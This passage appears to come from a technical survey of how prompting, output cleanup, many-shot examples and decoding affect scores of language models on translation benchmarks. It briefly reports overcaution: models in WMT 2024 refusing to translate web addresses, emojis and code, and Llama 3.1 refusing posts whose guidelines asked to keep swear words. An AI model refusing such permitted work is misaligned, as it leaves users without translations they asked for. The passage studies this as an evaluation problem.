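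Cutting doesn't help when there is no translation to recover. For OPT, a model that Meta trained mostly on English, it raised the zero-shot French-to-English score on FLORES from 2.6 to 39.4, but the English-to-Hindi score stayed at 0.1. The rule also made almost no difference to the scores of mT0, a multilingual model fine-tuned on prompted tasks, although contamination may have inflated mT0's FLORES scores.

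### Output in the wrong language

Cutting doesn't help if the text that remains is in the wrong language. Bawden and Yvon ran a language identification program on the cut WMT outputs. When the model translated from English to Hindi with no examples in the prompt, the program didn't identify 509 of the 2,507 outputs as Hindi, and it classified 476 of those as English. With one example, the number fell to 76.

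Outputs in the wrong language could account for most of the remaining difference between BLOOM's zero-shot and one-shot scores in this direction. About 20% of the zero-shot outputs were in the wrong language. If they matched nothing in the references, the zero-shot score of 12.1 corresponds to about 15.2 for the outputs in Hindi. The same calculation raises the one-shot score from 15.7 to 16.2, so the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.0. These figures are approximate because names and numbers can match in any language and the language identification program makes mistakes.

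When a model scores badly because it wrote in the wrong language, the score may reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of ability. Adding a single sentence pair to the prompt brought most of BLOOM's outputs into the right language, and one pair can't teach a model to write Hindi. The prompt's wording had an even larger effect. When Bawden and Yvon asked "What is the Hindi translation of the sentence", followed by the sentence, the language identification program classified only 10 outputs as Hindi, compared with about 2,000 under another prompt. *OLA* (2026), a paper on conversations that mix languages, likewise describes earlier studies of models that ignored an explicit language request as mainly about failures to follow instructions or keep to one language.

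Answering in the wrong language may reflect poor translation ability, since models do it more often in languages they know poorly. In tests by Schmidtová and colleagues, TowerInstruct, a model tuned for translation, tended to answer in other languages when asked to translate Czech into Ukrainian, even when the prompt had no mistakes. The team attributes this to the model's poor support for the two languages.

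*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) looks for the cause inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional output from the middle ones. In Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, these provisional outputs were often correct answers in a language other than the target. For well-supported target languages, the later layers turned them into correct answers in the right language. For languages such as Marathi, the correct answers disappeared in the later layers and no correct translation replaced them. On this account, the model gets the meaning right but can't express it in the target language, so better instructions wouldn't fix the problem.

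Both explanations can be true at once. A model that has seen little Hindi probably gives Hindi words a low probability, so it needs a clearer signal from the prompt before it starts writing in Hindi. One example was usually enough for BLOOM, so the prompt is the better explanation for most of the 509 outputs. When a model keeps writing in the wrong language despite clear labels and several examples, lack of ability becomes more likely.

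Some outputs are in the right language but contain no translation. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages that the tested models handled very badly. Many outputs were entirely invented, either unrelated to the source or sharing only its topic, while others translated the source but added invented content. In medical conversations, the models often made up the entire set. Most of this output contained no correct translation that a cutting rule could extract.

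### Several languages in one answer

A strict output format can make good translations harder or easier to extract, depending on the model. In *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation*, Arcan (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models that can run on an ordinary computer. The models translated 1,012 English sentences from FLORES, either into one language at a time or into a family of related languages at once. When translating into several languages at once, they had to return JSON, a structured text format, with each translation following a label for its language so that a program could find it.

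For German, Dutch, Danish and Swedish, these are the average BLEU scores without examples, and the number of sentences for which the model returned all four translations:

| Model | One language at a time | Four languages in JSON | Complete sets, out of 1,012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 25.4 | 0.9 | 347 |
| Mistral | 14.6 | 23.7 | 999 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 19.1 | 25.7 | 972 |

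Llama scored highest when it translated into one language at a time, but it almost completely failed when it had to return all four, with a BLEU score of 0.9. The translations it did return averaged 78.7 on COMET, compared with 82.1 for its single translations, so the low BLEU score doesn't mean they were bad. Arcan describes the scores as covering only the translations produced, but the contrast between BLEU and COMET suggests that BLEU counted missing ones as empty text. If a model returned ordinary translations for only 34% of the text, BLEU's brevity penalty alone would lower a score of 25.4 to about 3.7.

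Llama's trouble with the format varied with the languages and the prompt. It returned 925 complete sets when Arcan asked for five Romance languages, but only 347 for the Germanic languages. Adding five examples similar to the source sentence raised the Germanic figure to 499 but lowered the Romance figure to 880. The examples show the model the format, but they also lengthen the prompt, which Arcan thinks may be difficult for small models to handle.

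Mistral and Qwen did better when they had to return four translations in JSON than when they had to return one. A likely reason is that JSON separates each translation from anything else the model writes, whereas in the single-language test any added remark counted as part of the translation. The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. Adding five similar examples to the single-language prompt raised Mistral's average BLEU from 14.6 to 25.6, about the same as its 25.4 in JSON with examples. Its chrF++ rose much less, from 48.9 to 53.9, as expected if the main change is that the extra text disappears.

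### Commentary and refusals

Commercial models have caused similar problems in official competitions. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined eight language models' submissions to WMT 2024, which were made through the organisers' scripts. The prompt included three examples in which the answer was only a translation, but most of the models still sometimes refused to translate, explained their choices or offered several versions.

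Refusals were the most common problem. Claude 3.5 mostly refused to translate texts it treated as harmful or copyrighted, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large also refused web addresses, emojis and computer code. Among the outputs with commentary, 83% offered alternative translations, usually because the short source text gave too little context to choose between them.

To see how this affected the rankings, Briakou and colleagues removed every source segment for which any of the eight models had refused or added commentary, which was at most 13% of the segments in any language. On an automatic metric, Gemini 1.5 Pro had been in the top group for two of eight target languages, and after the removal it was in the top group for six. In the human ratings for German, Gemini's MQM score improved from 2.20 to 1.36 (lower is better) and overtook GPT-4's, which barely moved, from 1.58 to 1.59.

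Removing segments probably didn't favour Gemini much by leaving easier text, because GPT-4, which almost never refused or commented, scored the same after the removal. The MQM penalties for refusals and comments are also large, usually between 5 and 25 points. Raters most often marked them as additions, omissions or non-translations, but were inconsistent about which to use.

These models are now outdated, but researchers still write prompts to prevent commentary. Briakou and colleagues found that asking for "the translation and nothing else" worked quite well, and the prompt in *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) asks the model to be brief and leave out notes and discussion. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) measures such failures directly with a "clean translation rate", the share of outputs that contain no explanation and that a language identification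 program doesn't assign to a wrong language with more than 60% confidence. Of three prompts, the one that told the model to output only the target text gave the cleanest results.

Another option is to let the model write extra text but have it mark the translation. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) prompted models to put each translation between a pair of tags, and reported how many of the 51,840 translations expected from each system a program could extract. Parsing errors can be rare with this kind of method. *TQLite* (2026) found that well under 1% of language models' JSON answers were unreadable, although its models were judging translations rather than producing them. Together with Arcan's results, this suggests that format errors are now mainly a problem with small models, but there is little direct evidence from translation with the newest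 large models.

### Valid translations that follow other conventions

A model can also lose points with a clean output in the right language if the reference follows conventions that the prompt didn't mention. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) studies this with social media posts, which are full of misspellings, slang, hashtags and stretched words like "goooal". It compares four test sets and finds that their human translators worked under different guidelines. The translators for RoCS-MT had to turn almost everything into standard French, while those for PFSMB corrected mistakes but kept the informal style, so "ouiii" became "yesss". The two sets agreed on only 5 of 12 points.

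One post in RoCS-MT reads "Im lateraly cryign and shakigm rn". Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 translated it as "Je pleure et je tremble en ce moment", which drops "literally" but is otherwise a natural translation. It scored 82.5 on COMET. With the RoCS-MT guidelines in the prompt, Gemma produced the reference translation word for word and scored 97.4.

Across whole test sets, the effect depended on how far Gemma's usual output was from the guidelines. On RoCS-MT, the matching guidelines added only 0.2 COMET points because Gemma already tended to write standard French, and guidelines from the other three sets lowered its score. On MMTC, a set of French posts, adding guidelines raised the score by up to about 9 points. Most of that gain came from the usernames at the start of posts, which Gemma had been leaving out. The human translators had been told to copy the usernames and Gemma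 had not, so they had been doing slightly different tasks.

Nishimwe and colleagues also used a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Under this metric, Gemma's scores barely changed between guidelines, which supports the view that most of the outputs were about equally good translations in different styles. But the metric is less reliable for very informal text, and it gave lower scores to outputs produced under PFSMB's guidelines.

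More detailed instructions don't help every model. Tower mostly ignored the guidelines in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests with guidelines and at most 3% without them, probably because the guidelines told it to keep swear words. Its COMET score on one set fell by as much as 6 points. A refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have translated the post, but an empty output counts as zero in the average.

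### Whether surplus text should count

One objection to cutting the output before scoring is that users don't get the cut version. Someone who asks for a translation and receives it in five languages has to find the right one, and someone who gets a refusal has no translation. On this view, 3.4 is the accurate score for BLOOM, because nobody received the output that scored 30.2.

But the raw score measures usability, not translation ability. A developer can build Bawden and Yvon's rule into a product with a few lines of code, so that users see only the first translation. Cutting the output would not, however, make OPT translate into Hindi. Since the rule does not use the reference, an evaluator can include it in the permitted procedures *E*, and the difference between 3.4 and 30.2 then counts towards the elicitation gap.

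BLEU is also a poor measure of usability. A reader can ignore forty extra words after a correct translation, though they lower the score by 83 points, and may welcome alternative translations of an ambiguous phrase. But a single misplaced bracket can make four good translations useless to a program that expects JSON. An evaluator who cares about usability can count clean outputs, refusals and complete sets, and report them next to a quality score for the translations themselves. Llama produced 347 complete sets out of 1,012, which would rule it out for a website that needs all four languages at once, but not for one that needs and requests only German.

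## Languages the model hardly knows: do more examples reveal ability or add it?

PaLM gained little from more than five examples when it translated into German, and many evaluators still stop at five or ten. This limit does little harm for French or German, because the model learned these languages in training and the examples only have to show the task, the layout and perhaps the style. It can matter a great deal for a low-resource language, which has little text available for training. The model may not have learned even ordinary words of such a language. Five twenty-word sentences contain at most a hundred different words, while a thousand contain 20,000 words of running text and show the common words in many contexts.

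### From 0 to 1,000 examples in ten languages

*An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on ten such languages: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. The test had 997 sentences from FLORES+, an extended version of FLORES, and the examples came from a separate set of 1,012 sentences in the same collection. These are the chrF++ scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it translated from English with randomly chosen examples:

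| Target language | 0 examples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight (Morocco) | 2.6 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Oro (Nigeria) | 13.6 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Ladin (a Romance language) | 38.9 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Anaang (Nigeria) | 15.9 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Ibibio (Nigeria) | 25.0 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 34.5 |
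| Emakhuwa (a Bantu language) | 26.8 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 36.0 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 56.8 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 60.8 |
| Quechua | 33.4 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 36.7 | 38.8 |
| Efik (Nigeria) | 31.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43.9 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

Increasing the number of examples from 0 to 1,000 added between 3.7 points (Sudanese Arabic) and 35.6 points (Tamazight). Increasing it from 10 to 1,000 still added between 2.0 and 18.1 points.

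With five examples, Gemini scores 23.3 for Oro and 58.3 for Mauritian Creole. With 1,000 examples, Oro gains another 19.6 points and Mauritian Creole only 2.5. If the permitted procedures *E* include up to 1,000 random examples, the elicitation gap of the five-example prompt is nearly eight times as large for Oro as for Mauritian Creole. Mauritian Creole developed largely from French, so Gemini presumably already had much of the vocabulary.

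Lu and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in examples adds a similar number of points. For Oro, the three tenfold steps from 1 to 1,000 added 7.1, 10.2 and 7.9 points. The curve was flattening by the last doubling, from 500 to 1,000, which added only 1.2 points.

Translation into English improved much less. Gemini already writes good English, so the examples can only help it understand the source.

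chrF++ can also rise before the translations become useful. Lu and colleagues asked a native speaker of Oro to rate Gemini's translations of one sentence, about valves that release pressure from an oil system, on a scale from 0 to 100. The outputs with 1 and 10 examples both got 0, although Gemini's average chrF++ score for Oro rose by 7.1 points over that range. The output with one example looks like Igbo, a much larger Nigerian language. The translation became adequate only with 100 examples or more, and the version with 250 got a 60. This is a single sentence, which Lu and colleagues offer as an illustration and not as a systematic test.

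### Better examples and longer prompts

Evaluators can get most of the benefit with fewer examples if they choose them well. For each test sentence, Lu and colleagues retrieved the examples whose English side was most similar, using BM25, a search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Across the ten languages, the average score was 40.3 with 50 retrieved examples, about the same as with 250 random ones (40.2). With 250 retrieved examples, it was 41.2, half a point below the average with 1,000 random ones.

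Retrieval had made PaLM's Chinese translations worse, but FLORES+ is a much cleaner pool than the web data used in that experiment. The advantage of retrieval disappeared at 1,000 examples because both methods were then using nearly all of the 1,012 pairs.

Retrieval also saves money. Lu and colleagues spent more than $30,000 on access to commercial models, about three quarters of it on prompts with 500 or more examples. For Efik and Anaang, adding a dictionary to 25 retrieved examples changed their scores by about half a point at most, and adding another 25 examples always helped more. The dictionaries were small and contained errors, so better ones might have helped more.

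The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, sometimes failed with 500 or 1,000 examples. Some prompts exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Others fit but lowered the score. With retrieved examples for Ibibio, Llama scored 27.5 with 500 examples but only 20.4 with 1,000, below its 21.6 with one. Testing Llama only with the longest prompt would have understated its ability about as much as testing it with a single example.

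*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* extended the prompts to about a million tokens, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that were built for such long inputs. The models translated between Javanese or Sundanese and English or Indonesian. The gains levelled off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, or about 200 to 800 sentence pairs if each pair takes 80 tokens. Quality often fell once the examples filled more than half of the context window, and for one model, Qwen 2.5, it occasionally dropped to the zero-shot level or below.

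Qwen's outputs also got longer near the limit, which suggests overgeneration, but truncating them barely changed the scores, so the translations themselves had probably got worse. The plateau may come later for larger models, which the study didn't test. The study's examples came from a different collection than the test sentences, whereas Lu and colleagues drew both from FLORES+. Examples from the same collection can teach a model the subject matter and the translators' habits as well as the language.

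### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

The rise from 23.3 to 42.9 has two possible explanations. The examples may have revealed an ability, if the model already knew Oro but needed many examples to use that knowledge. Or they may have added to its ability by supplying words and grammar it didn't have. The five-example score understates the model's prior knowledge of Oro only to the extent that the first explanation is right. The task location argument assumes that the model already has such knowledge.

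Kalamang is the clearest case of examples adding ability. About 130 people speak it, on and around an island off West Papua in Indonesia, and it barely appears on the web. Tanzer and colleagues (2024) turned it into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the benchmark supplies a grammar of Kalamang written by a linguist, a bilingual word list and 375 sentence pairs. *SIEVE* (2026) uses a shortened version of the book, about 50,000 tokens long, and omits sample questions so that they don't leak into future training data.

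Tanzer and colleagues claimed that a model could learn to translate Kalamang with only the grammar book in its prompt. This seemed to show a model studying a language much as a linguist would, by reading about its rules. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, checked what in the book was responsible. They separated the example sentences and word pairs, which have English translations, from the explanations. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts and had it translate 100 sentences in each direction:

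| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang (chrF++) | Kalamang to English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Sentence pairs similar to the test sentence | 900 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

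With no material, Gemini wrote fluent sentences unrelated to the source. For example, it translated a sentence meaning "He has a kidney-disease" as "You are very kind". A score of 11 or 12 is therefore close to what unrelated text gets by chance, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the prompt.

Although the translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book's text, a prompt with only those examples scored about the same as the whole book for translation into English and 3.6 points lower for translation into Kalamang. A prompt of about 900 words, with sentence pairs chosen to share words with the test sentence, scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book for translation into Kalamang. The explanations alone scored lowest of the five prompts that included Kalamang material. Even that score probably came partly from vocabulary, because the explanations quote about a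 third of the Kalamang words in the test.

Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models can use grammatical explanations for translation, but another of their results suggests that a linguist's annotations can help. Many of the book's examples have glosses, which are labels giving the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word. Adding glosses to a cleaned-up list of the sentence pairs raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but made no real difference for translation into English. The glosses may have helped mainly because they work like a dictionary. The test is small and its sentences are short and easy, so differences of two or three points don't mean much.

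The team repeated the experiment with FLORES sentences in Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini could already translate to some extent. The grammar book made almost no difference for Nepali. For English to Guarani, the score was 26.6 without any material, 22.2 with the grammar book, and 29.2 with a few similar sentence pairs.

The score of 34.4 for Kalamang still reflects the model's ability. Gemini had to find the relevant words, work out the endings and build a sentence that occurs nowhere in the book. Weaker models do this much less well. With the translated examples, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 9.7 into Kalamang, compared with Gemini's 30.8. The 34.4 is therefore good evidence that Gemini can learn from text in its prompt, but not that it could translate Kalamang before it had the book.

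The distinction hardly matters to someone who needs a Kalamang text translated, as long as the book is available. It matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a model learned in training, or to compare how well it translates Kalamang and French. The model needs a book in its prompt for Kalamang but only one line for French, so even equal scores would measure different things.

### How to tell revealing from adding

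Most low-resource languages fall between French and Kalamang in how well the model knows them, and examples probably both reveal ability and add it. Several kinds of evidence bear on how much they do of each.

**The shape of the curve** is the easiest evidence to obtain. Gemini's Tamazight score rose from 2.6 with no examples to 27.2 with one. Lu and colleagues examined the outputs and found that Gemini had been writing valid Tamazight in Latin letters, while the references use the Tifinagh script. One example was enough to make it switch. The 24.6-point gain clearly revealed ability that Gemini already had and that the zero-shot score had badly understated.

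A slow rise like Oro's is harder to interpret. We would expect one if each new batch of examples supplied more words, and the native speaker's ratings fit that explanation. But a model could also improve slowly because it stops drifting into a neighbouring language or picks up the translators' spelling. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning, where accuracy can improve with more data whether training brings out a latent capability or teaches a new one, so the standard measures don't cleanly distinguish the two. But a latent capability may need very little data to bring out, so a sudden jump is more informative than a slow climb.

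Comparing models also doesn't show whether examples reveal ability in Oro or add it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 all scored between 13.6 and 14.5 without examples. With random examples, their best scores were 42.9, 34.8 and 28.8. Gemini may have had more hidden knowledge of Oro, or it may be better at learning from a long prompt. The scores without examples are too close to what unrelated text would score for us to tell which explanation is right.

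**Examples from another domain** test whether the content of the examples matters. If they only have to signal "write in Efik", Bible verses should work about as well as encyclopedia sentences. If they have to supply vocabulary, Bible verses should do worse, since the Bible doesn't mention valves or oil tanks. Lu and colleagues tried this with Gemini, using BM25 to retrieve examples from both sources:

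| Target language | 0 examples | 1,000 from the Bible | 1,000 from FLORES+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efik | 31.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 |
| Ibibio | 25.0 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 57.0 | 61.1 |
| Quechua | 33.4 | 32.5 | 38.8 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 25.3 | 43.2 |

For Efik, Bible verses helped almost as much as FLORES+ examples, which fits the idea that examples reveal existing ability, though the total gain was so small that this is weak evidence. For Oro, Bible verses gave less than half the improvement, which suggests that much of the gain from the FLORES+ examples came from their content.

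A gain from Bible verses doesn't prove that the model already knew the language, because a Bible also contains thousands of common words and all the basic grammar, and a model could learn a good deal from it. A model that does know the language may still score poorly with these examples, because a Bible translation may use older spellings or a different dialect from the reference translations. Gemini scored slightly lower on Quechua with 1,000 Bible examples than with none, which is hard to explain unless the verses pushed it towards a style or spelling that the references don't use.

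*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* reports a more extreme comparison, using examples that contained no translations, only instructions and answers in Javanese or Sundanese. For Javanese to English, these examples raised Qwen's chrF++ score from 40.0 to at most 43.3, nearly as high as sentence pairs did (43.9). They couldn't have shown which English word matches which Javanese one, so Qwen must already have learned many of the matches or inferred them. For English to Javanese, they added only 0.5 points, compared with 2.7 for sentence pairs. Examples may therefore reveal ability when the model translates into English but add it when the model translates into Javanese.

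Words that are absent from the examples provide more direct evidence. If a model correctly translates a word that occurs nowhere in the prompt, it must have already known that word, unless the word is a name or a loanword, or the model made a lucky guess. Kalamang has borrowed words from Indonesian, for example, and in one sentence Gemini translated a person's name, "Camat", as "District Officer", which is what the word means in Indonesian.

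Aycock and colleagues measured what share of the different words in the reference translations appeared in each prompt, rather than scoring individual words this way. This share explained 84% of the variation in scores between prompts into Kalamang and 87% into English. That strongly supports the view that examples add ability, since the scores depended so heavily on which words the prompt supplied. But the short prompts with similar sentence pairs scored 38.9 and the full list of pairs scored 26.6, even though both covered 46.3% of the Kalamang words over the whole test. The model also has to find the right pair, which is easier in a short prompt.

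A researcher can disguise a language so that the model can't recognize its words, instead of looking for words missing from the prompt. Pei, Liu and colleagues did this with Manchu, an endangered language of northeast China, in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025). They replaced each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that "amban" became "encep". They applied the same cipher to the test sentences and to the Manchu in the dictionary and examples. No training text contains this invented language, so the model can't use what it knew of Manchu words and must rely on the prompt alone.

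Before using the cipher, Pei and colleagues found that a dictionary and ten similar examples raised GPT-4o's chrF score from 21.9 to 33.7, mostly because of the dictionary. Excerpts from a grammar book hardly helped. With the cipher, every model's score fell, but most fell only slightly. So the models knew a little Manchu, but most of their performance came from the prompt. DeepSeek-V3's score fell noticeably more, possibly because its large Chinese training data included more Manchu.

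The cipher is the best of these tests because it keeps the examples the same and changes only whether prior knowledge can help. However, enciphered words may split into more unusual tokens, which would make them harder to process and exaggerate the role of prior knowledge. The cipher also leaves word order and regular endings intact, so a model trained on a related language could still benefit. Pei and colleagues tested only translation into English, and a model might do much worse translating into the enciphered language. Running the same test on Oro would give a good idea of how much of Gemini's 42.9 depends on prior knowledge of Oro.

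**A comparison with fine-tuning** shows whether training on the same sentence pairs achieves more than putting them in the prompt. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 on either 250 or all 1,012 pairs for English to Efik, with a method called LoRA that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. They then tested each version with retrieved examples as well (chrF++):

| Model | 0 examples | 25 | 250 |
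|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, no fine-tuning | 19.8 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 250 pairs | 24.1 | 28.2 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned on 1,012 pairs | 27.3 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no fine-tuning | 31.3 | 34.4 | 35.4 |

Twenty-five examples in the prompt did slightly better than fine-tuning on all 1,012 pairs. Combining the two methods raised Gemma's score to 30.1, less than a point above its score with 250 examples alone. The results for Ibibio were similar.

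Both methods used the same 1,012 pairs, and both ended up near 30. They may have revealed the level of Efik that Gemma had all along, or each may have taught it most of what can be learned from those pairs. The table doesn't distinguish these explanations. It does show that examples still help after fine-tuning, when the model no longer needs to be told which task or language is wanted. The extra 2.8 points, from 27.3 to 30.1, are therefore unlikely to come from task location. They may come from having the right words in the prompt, even though Gemma had already trained on them.

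Gemini scored higher without any examples than Gemma did with both fine-tuning and 250 examples. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain Gemma's lower score. A more likely explanation is that Gemini learned more Efik in training.

Fine-tuning is less reliable evidence of hidden ability when the language is completely new to the model. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters that had not been trained on Kalamang, on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the grammar book. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini given the whole book, but almost 6 points lower than Gemini when translating into English. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, mT5, on 3,520 Manchu pairs, and it performed extremely badly. Whether a model can learn a language from a thousand or so pairs evidently depends on the model, and NLLB had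 the advantage of already being trained to translate.

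## What a single prompt and a single answer leave out

Even with a grammar book in the prompt, Gemini translated Kalamang one sentence at a time, and the researchers scored its first attempt. Most of the tests so far had the same limits. Professional translators usually see the whole document. They consider several phrasings, look things up and revise their drafts. A test that allows none of this can understate a model's ability even with an excellent prompt.

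### Sentences without their neighbours

A single sentence often doesn't contain enough information to translate it correctly. In German, the pronoun in "It is broken" depends on whether "it" is a lamp, a table or a car, because the German nouns have different genders. A model that gets only this sentence has to guess, and a wrong guess counts as a translation error.

Vilar and colleagues acknowledged that PaLM had seen much longer contexts in training than the isolated sentences they gave it. They used isolated sentences partly because, when a model translates a whole document, its sentences may not line up one to one with those of the reference. The evaluator then has to score long passages, which BLEURT cuts off and people find hard to rate reliably.

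In *Translating Step-by-Step*, Briakou, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how context affected translation by a later model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used about 130 texts of at most 250 words from WMT 2024, which WMT had split into segments of a sentence or a paragraph. They joined the separately translated segments back together before scoring, so that all three methods were judged on the same stretches of text. They scored the translations with MetricX-23, a learned metric from Google that estimates how serious the errors are, so lower scores are better.

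| What Gemini translated | English to German | English to Chinese | English to Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| One segment, with no context | 1.98 | 3.65 | 2.60 |
| One segment, with the document in the prompt | 1.86 | 3.33 | 2.19 |
| The whole text at once | 2.02 | 3.91 | 2.47 |

Adding the document to the prompt lowered the error score in all three languages, though the difference for German wasn't statistically significant. Translating the whole text at once gave Gemini the same context, but for German and Chinese the scores were slightly worse than with no context. Perhaps producing a long translation is harder, which cancels the benefit of the context. PaLM's translations may therefore have been worse because it translated sentences in isolation, but translating whole documents at once would not necessarily have improved them.

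### Choosing among several outputs

Greedy decoding returns one translation, but the model may assign nearly as much probability to others, some of which may be better. An evaluator can sample several candidates and select one without looking at the reference.

One way to select is to score each candidate with a quality estimation model, a learned metric that sees only the source and the translation. Another is to pick the candidate that agrees best with the others, which researchers call minimum Bayes risk decoding. If *C* is the set of candidates and *u(y′, y)* measures how well candidate *y* matches candidate *y′*, the method selects

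$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}u(y',y).$$

Suppose most of the candidate translations of the French sentence about the cat have "sofa" or "couch" and one has "roof". The candidate with "roof" matches the others poorly, so it is unlikely to win.

Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, tried both methods on the ChatGPT of early 2023. They used COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, for quality estimation, and ordinary COMET as the measure of agreement. These are the results for English to Czech, with the cost in tokens relative to greedy decoding:

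| Method | COMET | BLEURT | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 90.04 | 80.98 | 1 |
| One random sample | 89.20 | 79.81 | 1 |
| ChatGPT chooses from 5 samples | 90.21 | 81.07 | 6 |
| COMETKiwi chooses from 50 | 91.52 | 82.80 | 23 |
| Best agreement among 50, by COMET | 92.21 | 82.66 | 23 |
| Best of 50 when compared with the reference | 93.75 | 85.29 | 23 |

The method in the last row can't be used in practice because it needs the reference translation, but it shows that ChatGPT's samples included much better translations than the greedy one. Selecting without the reference achieved part of that improvement. Sampling 20 candidates instead of 50 gave most of the benefit with less than half the computation. The gains were much smaller for translation into English. From German, for example, selecting from 50 candidates by agreement raised BLEURT only from 74.50 to 74.80.

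ChatGPT was bad at picking the best of its own translations. When it chose from five, its COMET score was no higher than with greedy decoding in six of the eight directions. Asking it to write a new translation based on the five didn't help much either.

Selection made a far larger difference to LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta. From English to Czech, greedy decoding gave a BLEURT score of 52.3, and 21.5% of the outputs were in the wrong language. Choosing from 50 samples with COMETKiwi raised BLEURT to 66.9 and reduced wrong-language outputs to 3.6%, so part of the improvement came from avoiding the wrong language. With beam search, the usual decoding method for dedicated translation systems, 46.4% of outputs were in the wrong language, more than twice the share with greedy decoding. An evaluator who used beam search by default would have badly understated LLaMA's translation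 ability.

Briakou and colleagues later tested a similar procedure, called MAPS, on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini wrote three translations based on its own notes about keywords, the topic and similar examples, and a version of MetricX selected one. Compared with direct translation, the error score fell from 3.91 to 3.25 for Chinese and by less for German and Japanese. The error scores also came from MetricX, which gives MAPS an advantage.

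### Selecting and scoring with the same metric

Choosing the candidate translation with the highest metric score favours candidates that the metric overrates. Suppose 20 translations are equally good and the metric's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.9 points above the average. If the evaluator reports that score, selection will seem to have improved the translation by about 1.9 points, even though the selected translation is no better than the rest.

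Selecting by agreement is a less direct case, because the metric compares candidates with each other and not with the real reference, but the metric's score can still mislead. In Farinhas and colleagues' results for LLaMA, selecting by COMET agreement among samples drawn at a temperature of 1 raised the English-to-Czech COMET score slightly compared with greedy decoding, from 71.6 to 72.0, but clearly lowered BLEURT, from 52.3 to 49.1.

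At a lower temperature, agreement by COMET scored 1.8 COMET points higher than selection by COMETKiwi, but 3.3 BLEURT points lower. An evaluator should therefore score the selected translations with a metric that wasn't used to select them. This isn't a complete safeguard, because COMETKiwi, COMET and BLEURT were all trained on human ratings and may share some errors. Human raters would be a better check, but Farinhas and colleagues couldn't afford them.

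### Research, draft, revise

A language model writes a translation from left to right and can't go back to change the second word if the tenth shows it was a poor choice. Writing a draft first solves this problem, because the model can read the complete draft before it writes the final version. Notes written before the draft can help in a similar way, since the model predicts the translation from text that includes them.

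Briakou and colleagues divided the work into four stages. Gemini 1.5 Pro first listed phrases that it shouldn't translate word for word. It then wrote a draft that stayed close to the meaning, revised the draft to make it more fluent, and proofread the result in a new conversation. They developed the prompts on texts from WMT 2023 and measured what each stage contributed there, averaging over seven languages:

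| Stages | MetricX error |
|---|---|
| Direct translation | 3.25 |
| Draft only, with the new prompt | 3.22 |
| Research and draft | 2.64 |
| Direct translation, then revision | 2.54 |
| Research, draft and revision | 2.16 |
| All four stages | 2.06 |

The new draft prompt made almost no difference by itself, so better wording doesn't explain the improvement. Research and revision each helped, and they helped more together. On the WMT 2024 texts, which the team had set aside for the final test, the average error across nine languages fell from 3.04 to 2.20.

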